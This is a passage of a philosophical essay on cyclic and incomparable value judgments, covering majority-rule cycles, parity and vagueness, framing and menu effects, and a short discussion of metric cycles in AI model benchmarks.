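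To show that fixed lists can produce a cycle, Muñoz imagines three philosophers scored on three qualities:

| | Dina | Ellie | Fumi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Elegance | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Funniness | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 11 | 7 | 3 |

Adding up the scores puts Dina first, Ellie second and Fumi third. But if the better philosopher is the one who scores higher on most qualities, the three form a cycle. Dina beats Ellie on depth and funniness, Ellie beats Fumi on depth and elegance, and Fumi beats Dina on elegance and funniness. Every quality counts equally in every comparison and the scores never change, so comparison-dependent value does not cause this cycle.

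Muñoz credits earlier writers for the majority rule. In 1954, Kenneth May considered a version of majority voting in which aspects of one person's preference take the place of voters, and in 1986, Kenneth Arrow and Hervé Raynaud examined the rule as a method for making industrial decisions with several criteria. Muñoz's contribution is to apply the rule to the dispute over whether value depends on comparison.

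### Counting criteria and measuring differences

One objection to the majority rule is that it ignores how far ahead an item is on each criterion. Fumi beats Dina by one point on elegance and one on funniness, while Dina is ten points deeper. Fumi would still win if Dina were a million points deeper. Muñoz himself calls it ridiculous to insist that an item must be better overall because it wins on two criteria, even if it is vastly worse on a third. He uses the rule only to prove that fixed values do not guarantee transitivity.

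The objection works, however, only if a point of depth and a point of elegance are comparable amounts. If a referee marks depth from 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 10, the depth scores become 1, 0.5 and 0, and the totals become 2 for Dina, 2.5 for Ellie and 3 for Fumi. The ranking reverses although nothing about the philosophers has changed, while the majority verdicts stay the same. Adding scores makes sense only if there is a correct exchange rate between the criteria, and Arrow denied that there was one between different people's satisfactions. If a judge can only rank the philosophers on each quality, there are no amounts to compare.

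If there is an exchange rate between criteria, counting how many favor each option throws away information and can create a cycle that a careful judge should reject. The case for counting is stronger when there is no exchange rate, but it is not conclusive, because a judge could also decline to give an overall verdict, or choose weights and defend them.

Other rules take some account of size and still produce cycles. Temkin once had to decide whether to put a fireplace in his new house, and Muñoz sets out the options:

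| | No fireplace | Basic fireplace | Better fireplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | $0 | $800 | $1,100 |
| Comfort | None | Medium | High |

The basic fireplace seems worth $800, and the extra comfort of the better one seems worth another $300. But $1,100 seems too much for any amount of fireside comfort, so having no fireplace is better than having the better one. Muñoz reads these judgments as following a rule with the same structure as "ertnog". Under this rule, a large difference in cost decides which option is better, and comfort can decide when the difference is smaller. The candidate in Gustafsson's money-pump story had preferences of the same kind, putting rank first when salaries differed by $500 and salary first when they differed by $1,000.

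A rule like this is easier to defend than the majority rule, but the threshold is its weak point. Someone who pays $800 for comfort and would then pay another $300, but refuses to pay $1,100, has to explain why the total matters in one case and only the increase in the others.

Muñoz reconstructs a series like Rachels's using fixed scores and a threshold. In his series of 100 populations, the first has a hundred billion people with a quality of life of 100, and each of the others has ten times as many people as the one before and a quality of life one point lower. If two populations differ in average quality of life by less than 99 points, the one with more total wellbeing is better. Otherwise, the one with the higher average is better. Each population is then better than the one before it, but the first is better than the last.

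The cycle does not depend on the small steps, because the last population is better than the fiftieth, the fiftieth is better than the first, and the first is better than the last. It does not depend on vagueness either, because the cut-off is exact.

Another rule leaves out any criterion on which one of the two items has no score. Muñoz applies it to choices that affect who will exist, where a person who never lives has no level of wellbeing. Works in different media could have the same pattern. Suppose a critic gives these marks out of ten:

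| | Music | Pictures | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song | 9 | – | 4 |
| Wordless film | 4 | 9 | – |
| Illustrated poem | – | 4 | 9 |

If the critic compares each pair on the one thing both works have, the song beats the film on music, the film beats the poem on pictures, and the poem beats the song on words. Each win is by a clear margin, so the complaint that the method ignores the size of differences does not apply. It is doubtful, though, that the critic should ignore everything only one of the works has, since good pictures seem to count in a film's favour even when it is compared with a song.

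Muñoz thinks fixed scores explain such cycles better than the Essentially Comparative View does. A huge population contains a lot of wellbeing, which counts in its favor even when a large difference in quality outweighs it. But Muñoz allows that the disagreement may be only notational. On a view Broome holds, two theories of value are the same if they agree about every comparison. On either account of the cycle, a judge who reports it has judged correctly.

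### Cycles among the criteria in AI benchmarks

Tests of AI models provide real examples of cycles among criteria. MMLU is a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and HELM is an evaluation framework that records several measures of how language models perform on them. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, treated each measure as one vote on which model is better. In formal logic, they found this cycle among three older models:

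| | Accuracy | Time (seconds) | Answer length (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 2.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

Shorter times and answers are better. GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length.

The researchers searched each subject for cycles of this kind. They took six measures, including accuracy, running time and length, and tried every set of three. For each set, they looked for three models that formed a cycle, ignoring any measure on which two models were nearly tied. They found at least one cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects.

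That figure shows that cycles are widespread, but not that they are frequent. Six measures make 20 sets of three, and 22 models make 1,540 trios, so each subject had about 30,000 combinations in which a cycle could appear, and one cycle was enough for the subject to count. A separate analysis by Gordienko and colleagues gives a better idea of the rate. It compared 83 selections of three to nine models in every subject by accuracy, time and length. The majority verdicts formed a proper ranking in 3,825 of 4,731 cases, or 81%, and contained a cycle in the rest.

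A cycle in these data also doesn't prove that no model is really better. GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 in formal logic by being 0.08 seconds faster and using about a sixth of a byte less, although it answers 25 percentage points fewer questions correctly. Few users would agree that this makes it the better model. There is no natural way to weigh seconds and bytes against correct answers, but most people who need a model for a particular job could choose rough weights, and any fixed set of weights would remove the cycle.

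Averaging each model's rank on the three measures also removes cycles without requiring an exchange rate, but the order of two models can then depend on whether a third is included. In high school world history, Claude 3 Opus ranked ahead of GPT-3.5 among 15 models. When the researchers added Llama 2, which was less accurate than all 15, GPT-3.5 moved ahead of Claude 3 Opus. They found such reversals in 44 of the 57 subjects.

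Arrow proved in 1950 that any method that uses only rankings and has to work for every possible combination of them will have some such defect. If there are at least three items, no such method can always produce a transitive ranking, match unanimous verdicts, compare two items without reference to others, and keep a single criterion from deciding everything.

The theorem does not apply if the rankings have enough in common. Gordienko and colleagues describe three conditions under which majority verdicts are certain to be transitive:

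- **Single-peaked rankings.** One can arrange the models in a line so that each measure has a favourite, and models do worse on that measure the further they are from the favourite in either direction.
- **Group-separable rankings.** One can split any selection of three or more models into two groups so that every measure puts one group entirely above the other, though the measures may disagree about which group is on top.
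- **Distance-restricted rankings.** No two measures disagree about more than one pair of models.

The guarantees for single-peaked and group-separable rankings also require an odd number of measures.

Rankings of three items are single-peaked if some item never comes last. The rankings of Muñoz's philosophers don't meet this condition, since Fumi is last for depth, Dina for elegance and Ellie for funniness. They are also not group-separable, which for three items would require one that never comes in the middle.

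In the benchmark data, the conditions held most often when the measures were similar. Sets of three accuracy measures gave single-peaked rankings in 99.98% of cases. With one accuracy measure and two efficiency measures, the figure was 39.8%. The conditions guarantee a transitive majority ranking but are not necessary for one, and 80.8% of those cases still had one.

When the conditions fail, Gordienko and colleagues recommend checking the majority verdicts directly. Even if these contain a cycle, one model may still beat every other, and the cycle is among the rest. If no model beats every other, they suggest reporting the smallest group whose members all beat everything outside it, together with the conflicting verdicts inside the group. The user can then choose from the group according to what matters most for the task.

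They tried the procedure on 80 datasets from OpenML, a platform for machine learning data, comparing seven programs by accuracy, training time and running time. The majority verdicts produced a full ranking on 40 datasets, a single winner on another 21, and a shortlist on 18 of the remaining 19.

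## Incommensurable values and forced choices

Works of art, like the programs on those shortlists, may have no single order. Many philosophers think this happens because the works' values are incommensurable, meaning they share no common measure. One poem might then be neither better than another, nor worse, nor equally good. A judge who has to choose between such poems can end up with a cycle of choices without having had an opinion about every pair.

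### The small-improvement argument

Suppose a jury has to give a prize to either a sonnet, A, or a comic ballad, B. The sonnet is better made and the ballad is more inventive. After a long discussion, the jurors conclude that neither is the better poem. A small change to the sonnet suggests that the poems are not equally good either. Let A+ be the same sonnet after its author has fixed one clumsy line.

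1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. Therefore A and B are not equally good, because anything better than A would then also be better than B.

If two sacks of flour weigh exactly the same, adding a spoonful to one makes it heavier than the other. But if jurors could not choose between a sonnet and a ballad, improving one line of either poem would hardly settle the matter for them.

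Ronald de Sousa introduced the argument in 1974, and Joseph Raz made it influential with the example of a choice between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. Chang's *The Possibility of Parity* (2002) applies it to whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative.

The second premise needs some care, since improving one quality can make the whole worse. In *Dimensions of Value*, Hedden and Muñoz defend the principle behind it, that a thing is better overall than another if it is better on one dimension and at least as good on all the others. Decision theorists say that the first thing then dominates the second. A+ dominates A only if mending the line leaves the sonnet at least as good in every other respect.

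Critics mostly attack the first and third premises. Perhaps one poem really is better, or they really are equal, and the jurors cannot tell. Chang answers with a case in which ignorance seems unlikely. A drinker finds that a cup of coffee tastes neither better nor worse to her than a cup of jasmine tea. A slightly more fragrant tea would taste better than the first tea, but still not better than the coffee. Since the question is only how the drinks taste to her, there seems to be nothing left for her to find out. (The philosopher Jeff McMahan objected that the memory of one drink fades while she tries the other, so Chang suggests comparing two dresses side by side instead.)

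A jury has no such authority over which poem is better. For these cases, Chang offers a version of the argument that does not rely on anyone's verdict about a particular pair. It compares two very different careers as the salary of the first varies. The first career is better if the salary is high enough and worse if it is low enough. The argument assumes that a difference of one dollar cannot turn it from worse to better, so at some salary in between it is neither. If the careers were equal at that salary, 50 cents more would make the first one better and 50 cents less would make it worse. A difference of one dollar would then turn it from worse to better, which contradicts the assumption, so the careers are not equal at that salary.

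### Incomparable, on a par, or vague

Raz concludes that such items are incomparable. On his view "better", "worse" and "equal" are the only ways in which two things can compare, so if none of them applies, there is no comparison to report. (Usage varies: the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* finds no clear consensus on what "incomparable" means.)

Chang thinks that Raz has overlooked a fourth relation, which she calls being "on a par". Her argument starts from Talentlessi, an imaginary, very bad sculptor. Mozart is plainly more creative than Talentlessi, so a musician and a sculptor can be compared. Chang then imagines him improving in tiny steps, each in a single respect, until he is as creative as Michelangelo. It is hard to believe that one tiny step could make a comparable pair incomparable. If no step does, Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable, although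 neither is more creative and they are not equally creative.

Chang admits that this reasoning fails where nothing can be traded off against anything else. Suppose two people's wellbeing is 10 and 9 in one outcome and 9 and 10 in another, and nobody can weigh one person's wellbeing against the other's. The outcomes can then be compared only by dominance, which does not rank them. If the 9 in the second outcome rises to 10, the second outcome dominates the first, so a small change turns an incomparable pair into a comparable one. Whether two poems are on a par or incomparable therefore depends on whether a critic can balance craft against invention at all.

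A third account is that "better" is vague. Broome (1997), in *Is incommensurability vagueness?*, thinks it is indeterminate whether Salisbury Cathedral is more impressive than Stonehenge. He imagines a chain of churches, from St Peter's in Rome down to a village chapel, each slightly less impressive than the one before. St Peter's is more impressive than Stonehenge and Stonehenge is more impressive than the chapel, but for some churches in the middle, the comparison with Stonehenge is indeterminate.

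One could say that for these middle churches it is false that either building is more impressive. But a sharp edge to this zone seems unlikely, because one church in the chain would be more impressive than Stonehenge while the next, almost identical, definitely would not be. Broome argues that the edge cannot be blurred either. For a church at the upper edge, it is false that Stonehenge is more impressive. If it were not also false that the church is more impressive, the church would have an advantage, and any advantage is enough to make it more impressive. So either the edge is sharp or the whole zone is vague, with neither claim true and neither false.

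The step from "has an advantage" to "is more impressive" is controversial. Dorr and colleagues give a counterexample in which a sculptor is soldering a bronze crown onto a bronze statue, and it is vague whether the crown is part of the statue yet. It is false that the original bronze is heavier than the statue, and not definitely false that the statue is heavier than the original bronze. Broome's principle then implies that the statue is already heavier, so at least some of the crown must be part of it, which contradicts the assumption that this is vague.

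The vagueness account can be defended without the principle. Elson does so in *Incommensurability as Vagueness*, arguing mainly that the account explains most of the puzzling features of these cases. In *Incommensurability and Vagueness*, Rabinowicz doubts that vagueness rules out incommensurability and describes a model that contains both.

Chang objects to the vagueness account because people may settle borderline cases arbitrarily, but not hard comparisons of value. If Herbert is borderline bald and Jack has to sort him as "bald" or "not bald", Jack may as well toss a coin. If Jill sorts Herbert the other way, they don't really disagree. But if Jack says that Mozart was more creative than Michelangelo and Jill says that he was not, they can argue about it, and a coin toss would not answer the question. The examples do differ in this way, though the difference may only show that people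 care more about creativity than about the word "bald".

### The case that everything is comparable

Dorr and colleagues reject both incomparability and parity. They argue that if two things can be judged for some quality at all, either one has more of it or they have it equally.

Dorr and colleagues draw part of their evidence from how people reason. From "Taylor's paper isn't as good as Kyle's", everyone seems entitled to conclude that Kyle's is better. If the papers could be unranked, the first statement could be true and the second false. An opponent can reply that anyone who uses "good" in a comparison presupposes that the papers are ranked. Dorr and colleagues answer that a teacher can say, "Even if Taylor's paper is better than Kyle's, she will only get an A−", without seeming to assume anything about how the two papers compare.

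Their other main argument relies on the principle that a good thing is better than one that is not good. Suppose a sonnet, A, is not a good poem, but A+, the same sonnet with one line mended, is. Suppose also that a ballad, B, is unranked against both. If B is good, it is better than A. If B is not good, A+ is better than B. Either way, B is ranked against one of them, which contradicts the supposition. So if some ballad is unranked against both versions of the sonnet, mending the line cannot be what makes the sonnet good.

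The same reasoning applies to the next small improvement, and the next, as long as there is always some rival poem that is unranked against both versions. A long series of such improvements can turn a dreadful sonnet into a superb one, and it would follow that either every version is good or none is. That is absurd. (Dorr and colleagues use clarinettists' careers that differ by $10 a year.)

A believer in unranked items can reply in two ways. The first is to say that no rival is unranked against both versions at the point where the sonnet becomes good. But the same problem arises where it becomes very good and where it becomes extremely good, and it is hard to see why rivals should be missing at exactly these points. The second is to reject the principle, as Gustafsson does in the case of "good". This seems the better reply, since the principle could hold for clearly good and clearly bad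 poems and fail only near the border. It still has a drawback, because people accept the principle as a general statement and not just for the clear cases.

Dorr and colleagues also explain why the small-improvement argument seems convincing. People say that the comedian George Carlin was not funnier than Richard Pryor, that Pryor was not funnier than Carlin, and that they were not equally funny. People also say of a man with thinning hair that he is not bald, but not not bald either. Dorr and colleagues suggest that "not" means "not definitely" in both cases. On this reading, neither comedian was definitely funnier, but one may still have been funnier.

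They add that people often use "equal" loosely. If the chair of a hiring committee says that two candidates have equally good CVs, it would be pedantic to object that teaching one more class would have put one of them ahead. Likewise, the jurors may first sort the poems into broad grades, with A and B in the same grade, and then switch to a finer scale to compare A with A+, in which case no single scale would make all three premises true.

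If this is right, the sonnet and the ballad do have an order, but neither order is definitely correct. The jurors would still have good reason not to announce a winner.

### What a coin toss does to the results

Suppose the organisers insist on a winner for every pair. A careful juror always picks A+ over A, because she can see that the mended line is better. She has no view on how either sonnet compares with the ballad, B, so she tosses a coin for each of those pairs. Her verdicts form a cycle if the tosses lead her to pick A over B and B over A+. The chance of this is ½ × ½, or one in four.

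A careless juror who tosses a coin for all three pairs also produces a cycle one time in four. Counting cycles cannot tell the two jurors apart, but their answers differ in other ways:

| | Careful juror | Careless juror |
|---|---|---|
| Picks A+ over A | 100% | 50% |
| Any cycle | 25% | 25% |
| Cycle: A+ over A, A over B, B over A+ | 25% | 12.5% |
| Cycle: A over A+, A+ over B, B over A | 0% | 12.5% |

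The comparison between A+ and A is the most useful, because a juror who tosses a coin every time has less than one chance in a thousand of picking A+ ten times in a row. The improvement has to be large enough for a competent reader to notice, or even a careful juror will waver. Passing this test does not prove that the sonnet and the ballad are unrankable, because a juror might be good at spotting clumsy lines but bad at comparing different kinds of poem.

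A model that gives each item one score cannot reproduce the careful juror's answers. Suppose she slips occasionally and picks A+ over A 95% of the time. The Bradley–Terry formula then puts A+ 2.94 points above A. If B scores halfway between them, the model predicts that B will beat A 81% of the time and lose to A+ 81% of the time, whereas the juror splits both pairs evenly. Moving B's score up or down brings one prediction closer to 50% and pushes the other further away. Rabinowicz makes the general point that no set of numbers can represent incommensurable items, even if the numbers show only the order.

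Whether the careful juror was wrong to produce a cycle depends on which account of the poems is correct. If they are incomparable or on a par, she chose by coin toss both times without claiming that either poem was better, so she has not contradicted herself. If "better" is vague, she may place the ballad above both sonnets, below both or between them, but none of these positions makes it worse than A and better than A+. To avoid the cycle, she should choose one position and use it to answer both questions. Chang would add that tossing a coin is a poor substitute for argument while there is still time to argue, although she accepts arbitrary decisions in an emergency.

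### When a frame settles the choice

The wording of a question can settle a choice between unranked options, just as a coin flip can. A frame is one way of describing an item or outcome. For example, the same beef can be described as "80% lean" or "20% fat". The usual rule is that a rational person's choice should not depend on the frame.

Sher and McKenzie's *Incomplete Preferences and Rational Framing Effects*, a commentary on the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez's defence of framing effects, points out that this rule assumes that the descriptions carry the same information and that the person's preferences are complete. If her preferences are incomplete, she may have two options that are unranked against each other, with no better option available. She can then choose one under the first description and the other under the second without rejecting a better option either time.

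Sher and McKenzie distinguish two reasons why preferences may be incomplete. Sometimes a person's values are imprecise. She may think that a mug is worth somewhere between $5 and $10, with no exact price at which she would be indifferent between buying it and not buying it. If the framing determines whether she buys it for $7, that is neither good nor bad. Sometimes a person's values conflict, as with the young man described by Jean-Paul Sartre who was torn between supporting his mother and fighting the Nazis. He can see the choice as a son or as a citizen, and each view gives a clear answer. He has to be able to take both views to understand the choice, and different descriptions may help him do so.

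So a juror may choose the sonnet when the organisers ask which poem deserves the prize, and the ballad when they ask which poem it would be worse to pass over. But a juror may not choose A over A+, however the question is worded, because Sher and McKenzie never permit choosing an option that is definitely worse than another on offer.

Sher and McKenzie's argument is mainly about single choices, and they note that repeated choices raise further problems. Suppose an editor has A+ on the cover of a magazine. Under one frame she replaces it with B, and under another she replaces B with A. Each exchange was between unranked poems, but she now has a worse version of the sonnet she started with. She could avoid this by remembering that she gave up A+ and refusing A afterwards. Sher and McKenzie also leave open how a person should reconcile conflicting values, so they do not claim that every frame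 is an equally good guide.

### Why "cannot be ranked" is not "equal"

A judge comparing the value of two items, such as poems, needs at least four possible answers: the first is better, the second is better, they are equal, or they cannot be ranked. It also helps to let her say "I don't know", which describes her own knowledge and might change with more reading, whereas "cannot be ranked" is a claim about the poems.

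A judge who calls two poems equal commits herself to more than if she says they cannot be ranked. If A equals B, then A+ is better than B, and if A equals B and B equals A+, then A equals A+. Neither inference holds for unranked items. A tester can therefore ask whether one small improvement to the sonnet would decide the matter. If the judge says yes, she meant that the poems were equal. If she says no, she meant that they were either unranked or level on some broad scale of grades. To find out which, the tester can ask whether A and A+ are level on that scale too.

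A careful judge can look inconsistent if a tie is the only alternative to picking a winner. She would have to report that A+ is better than A, that A ties with B, and that B ties with A+. No ranking fits all three verdicts, so the SAGE test of AI judges, which allows ties, would count them as a violation.

Treating unranked items as equal can also create cycles that were not in anyone's verdicts. Hedden shows in *Parity and Pareto* that this happens if one loosens the dominance principle, so that an item needs only to be "not worse" on the remaining dimensions instead of "at least as good". Three programmes for a poetry reading illustrate the problem:

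| | Opening poem | Middle poem | Closing poem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programme 1 | A+ | B | A |
| Programme 2 | A | A+ | B |
| Programme 3 | B | A | A+ |

Programme 1 has a better opening poem than programme 2, and its other two poems are not worse, since the ballad is unranked against both sonnets. Programme 1 is therefore better under the loosened principle. By the same reasoning, programme 2 is better than programme 3 because of its middle poem, and programme 3 is better than programme 1 because of its closing poem. These rankings form a cycle, although all three programmes contain the same poems. The original principle does not apply here, because a poem that is unranked against another is not worse than it but is not at least as good either.

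A judge who is allowed to answer that two items cannot be ranked could give that answer every time, which would make her perfectly consistent but useless. Even very different items are often easy to rank. Broome cannot think of any comparative that is indeterminate for every pair, and Chang observes that a very poor example of one kind is almost always comparable with a superb example of another. A judge is mistaken if she says that Mozart and the bad painter Talentlessi cannot be ranked for creativity, or that A cannot be ranked against its improved version, A+.

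## When context changes what is being judged

A guest at a party has first pick from a plate of cake. If there are two slices, x and a larger one, y, she takes x. If someone adds a third slice, z, that is larger than both, she takes y. This is an example of menu dependence, in which a person's preference between two items changes with the other items on offer.

Her choices break a rule that economists call contraction consistency, or Chernoff's condition. Someone who picks y from a list should still pick y when other items are removed. In *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, Baccelli and Mongin (2021) point out that this rule is more basic than transitivity. Someone who breaks it cannot be choosing the best item by any fixed comparison of x, y and z, so she has no "better than" relation that could be transitive or intransitive.

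Yet the guest is behaving sensibly, because she wants as much cake as she can get without taking the largest slice. Sen gives this example in *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), where he calls the idea of purely internal consistency "essentially confused". On his view, nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's aims, values or norms. A guest who wanted the most cake would be making a mistake if she chose the same way. In *Is the idea of purely internal consistency of choice bizarre?* (2012), Sen accepts that there are still practical reasons to use consistency conditions, provided they are defended in terms of what the chooser is trying to do.

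### Menus that set the standard and menus that inform

*Choice, internal consistency, and rationality* (Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu, 2009) distinguishes two ways a menu can affect a sensible choice. In one, nobody can state the chooser's criterion without mentioning the menu, as with "do not take the largest slice" or "do not take the last apple".

In an example Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa gave in 1957, an arbitrator has to divide ten points between two parties and awards five to each. It then turns out that the first party cannot receive more than five. The even split is still possible, but it would now give the first party its maximum and the second party only half of its maximum. An arbitrator who wants both sides to give something up might switch to four for the first party and six for the second. She could have chosen that division before and did not, so she breaks Chernoff's condition,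 but many people would think her fair.

In other cases the menu is evidence about the items on it. Luce and Raiffa also describe a diner who orders fish when the choice is fish or steak. When the waiter adds that the restaurant also has frog's legs and fried snails, the diner switches to steak, because he thinks only a good restaurant serves such things and only a good restaurant can be trusted with a steak. Sen describes a similar case, in which someone accepts an invitation to tea but declines it on learning that her host is also offering cocaine. The diner cares about good cooking and the guest about the company she keeps, and both could explain their concern without mentioning a menu.

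The two cases differ when the extra item is removed. If someone else takes the largest slice of cake, the guest should go back to preferring the smaller of the two that remain. But if the waiter says the frog's legs and snails have run out, the diner should still order steak, because he still knows that the restaurant is good. That knowledge would not explain a switch back to fish.

### Describing the options more finely

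Broome handles examples like these by including the relevant circumstances in the description of each option. The guest then follows a single policy both times, which is to take the second-largest slice.

The same method can remove a cycle. Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, retells Broome's story of Maurice, who would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because cities bore him, and would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because staying at home would then be cowardly. Turning down Rome involves no cowardice, so "staying at home" covers two different outcomes, and Maurice can rank all four without a cycle:

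1. Staying at home without being a coward
2. Visiting Rome
3. Going mountaineering
4. Staying at home as a coward

Broome counts two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. He calls such a difference a justifier, and in Maurice's case the justifier is cowardice.

Maurice can still lose money. Suppose he is booked to go mountaineering. He pays a little to change to Rome, then a little more to stay at home. Someone now offers him mountaineering again, which would make staying at home cowardly, so he pays a third time and is back where he began. Broome thinks this trick is unfair, like stealing a man's shirt and selling it back to him, because the new offer takes away the outcome Maurice had paid for. Filipović replies that the trader knows nothing Maurice does not. He argues that if finely described preferences leave Maurice open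 to this trick, people who use Broome's remedy cannot also defend transitivity as protection against exploitation.

Broome's remedy suits choices better than verdicts. Maurice changes what staying at home amounts to by refusing to go mountaineering, but a poem does not usually change when a judge compares it with another. Giving a prize to a competent sonnet may be unjust if the jury passes over a masterpiece, and proper if the other entries are poor. Whether the sonnet is better than some third poem, however, does not seem to depend on the other entries. A judge who appeals to context therefore has to explain how it changed what she was asked to judge, or else admit that it changed only what she knew or noticed.

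### Macbeth's two descriptions

Maurice's two ways of staying at home are different outcomes. Bermúdez, whose defence of framing effects Sher and McKenzie discuss, thinks that a rational person can value even the same outcome differently under two descriptions, or frames, while knowing it is the same.

Bermúdez gives the example of Macbeth, who is deciding whether to kill King Duncan, his kinsman and guest. Macbeth prefers bravely taking the throne to doing his duty to Duncan, and he prefers doing his duty to murdering the king. But he knows that he can take the throne only by murdering the king, so the two are the same act. Bermúdez calls such preferences quasi-cyclical. He thinks they can be reasonable because each description of the act brings out something that matters about it. These preferences conflict with the principle of extensionality, the usual rule that the way an option is described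 should not affect the choice.

Lau, in *Ceteris paribus preferences, rational framing effects, and the extensionality principle*, replies that these preferences carry an unspoken condition, "other things being equal". Someone who prefers coffee to tea does not contradict himself if he picks tea over an overpriced, watery coffee. Lau applies this to another of Bermúdez's examples, the Greek king Agamemnon, who can sail to Troy only if he obeys the goddess Artemis and sacrifices his daughter. Agamemnon prefers obeying Artemis to failing his fleet, and failing his fleet to murdering his daughter. He can hold both preferences in general and still reach one decision about this sacrifice after taking everything into account. Weisel and Zultan (2022), in *Frames, trade-offs, and perspectives*, similarly argue that Bermúdez has confused preferences over outcomes with preferences over aspects of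 outcomes. Macbeth likes one aspect of the killing and hates another, which is an ordinary trade-off.

Lau also has an answer for cases in which a frame does affect what it is rational to do. There is some evidence that students learn better if they think of intelligence as something they can develop. If so, a hard course may be worth taking only with that attitude. But taking the course with that attitude and taking it without are different options, so the case doesn't violate extensionality. Broome used the same kind of redescription for Maurice.

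These replies work well for Macbeth as long as he would give one answer to the question "All things considered, should I do it?" If his answer still changed with the wording, even with both descriptions in front of him, it would no longer help to say that each preference concerns one aspect. He might have incomplete preferences, so that neither option is better for him, or he might be confused. Weisel and Zultan themselves allow that a frame can sometimes change how a person perceives an aspect of an outcome in a way that nobody can break down into separate trade-offs.

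The same check applies to a critic who prefers one novel as a thriller and another as a portrait of a town. If she calls the first novel better overall whenever the tester mentions thrillers, but the second better overall whenever he mentions towns, she has answered the same question inconsistently.

### Judging alone and side by side

Experiments on people's judgments show large effects of context, but they differ in what the context contributes. Christopher Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked people to imagine that they were buying a music dictionary in a second-hand bookshop. Some saw one of two dictionaries and said how much they would pay for it. Others saw both and priced each. The average prices reversed:

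| | Entries | Condition | Price when seen alone | Price when seen together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary A | 10,000 | Like new | $24 | $19 |
| Dictionary B | 20,000 | Torn cover | $20 | $27 |

Different people priced the dictionaries alone and together, so the inconsistency is between groups, and no individual contradicted themselves. Hsee's explanation is that few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but anyone can see that a torn cover is a defect. People who saw both books could compare the number of entries. They learned something from the second dictionary, much as the diner did from the frog's legs, though the books themselves were the same. A judge who changes her mind for this reason has improved her judgment.

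Hsee's *Less Is Better* (1998) reports a reversal in which the separate judgments look even worse. People who saw only one serving of ice cream would pay an average of $2.26 for seven ounces overflowing a five-ounce cup, or $1.66 for eight ounces in a ten-ounce cup that was not full. People who saw both offered $1.56 for the seven ounces and $1.85 for the eight. Overflowing a cup does not make ice cream better, so the cup probably distracted people who saw only one serving, and seeing both corrected the mistake.

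Comparison does not always improve judgment. Hsee and Jiao Zhang (2004) argued in *Distinction Bias* that people who compare two things side by side can give too much weight to differences they would hardly notice when living with either one alone. Someone choosing between two loudspeakers in a shop may pay a good deal for a difference in sound that will never matter to her at home. Voorhoeve's explanation of the pain series describes a related danger, that people concentrate on whatever differs between two similar pains.

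The same issue arises in legal awards, where neither a market price nor personal taste can settle the answer. In *Predictably Incoherent Judgments*, Sunstein, Kahneman, Schkade and Ritov (2002) asked people to set punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant rather than compensate a victim. In one case, a manufacturer had made pyjamas that were not flame-resistant enough, and a child was burned when they caught fire. In another, a bank's dishonest dealings cost a second bank $10 million. People awarded more to the second bank than to the child when they judged each case alone, but more to the child when they judged the two side by side.

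Sunstein and colleagues explain this by the comparisons people make unprompted. People who see only the injured child compare the case with other injuries, and people who see only the fraud compare it with other frauds. The child's burns were moderate as injuries go, and $10 million is a lot of money. People ask how much worse it is to injure a child than to defraud a bank only when they see the two cases together. Official penalties show a similar pattern. At the time, a serious breach of American worker-safety rules carried a fine of up to $7,000, while a breach of the Wild Bird Conservation Act could cost $25,000. Each figure may have looked reasonable beside other penalties of its own kind.

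Context changed the set of cases that people used as a standard, not what they were judging, since the burns and the fraud stayed the same. Sunstein and colleagues think the separate awards are incoherent because people would themselves reject the pattern if they could see all of it. That objection is strong if the awards are supposed to express how outrageous each defendant's conduct was, but weaker if they should also deter, because an award that would deter a pyjama manufacturer might not deter a bank. Two cases are also a small sample, so a juror who ranked the child's case above the bank's might revise both awards on seeing a third case, in which a company had knowingly let someone die.

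### A third item that should not matter

The attraction effect is harder to defend as learning from a comparison. Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto reported it in 1982 in choices among products such as cars, beers and television sets. They began with two products, each better than the other in one respect, and added a third that was clearly worse than one of them but not clearly worse than the other. People then became more likely to choose the product that was clearly better than the third.

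The effect would occur if a jury were divided between the improved sonnet, A+, and the ballad, B, and someone then entered A, the version with the clumsy line. No juror would choose A, but seeing that A+ is clearly better than A would lead some jurors who would have chosen B to choose A+ instead.

If the jurors already knew both poems well, they learn nothing from the clumsy version about how A+ compares with B. It doesn't change either poem, and no rule of politeness or fairness is involved. It only draws attention to one comparison in which A+ is better. A juror who is swayed by that has made a mistake, or at least has let an irrelevant fact settle a choice about which she had no firm view. The verdict would be more defensible if the jurors did learn something from the clumsy version, for instance if it made them notice for the first time how hard the line was to get right.

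Researchers dispute how often the effect occurs outside the original kind of experiment. Across 38 studies reported in *The Limits of Attraction* (2014), Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin found the effect when they described products by numbers, such as a price and a quality score, but generally not when people could see or taste the options. Sybil Yang and Michael Lynn (2014) tried to produce it 91 times with various products and descriptions, and got a reliable effect only 11 times.

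Huber, Payne and Puto replied in the same year that many of these attempts did not meet the conditions the effect requires. People must notice that one item dominates the decoy, must not already strongly prefer one of the two main items, and must not find the decoy so unpleasant that it spoils the item it resembles. This is a fair defence of the effect's existence, but it implies that the effect is fragile. The failures with pictures and tastes matter most for judgments of art, because a reader comparing three poems is not comparing quality scores. The original results may show more about how people cope with two numbers they cannot weigh against each other than about how they judge things they can inspect.

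### If every redescription is allowed

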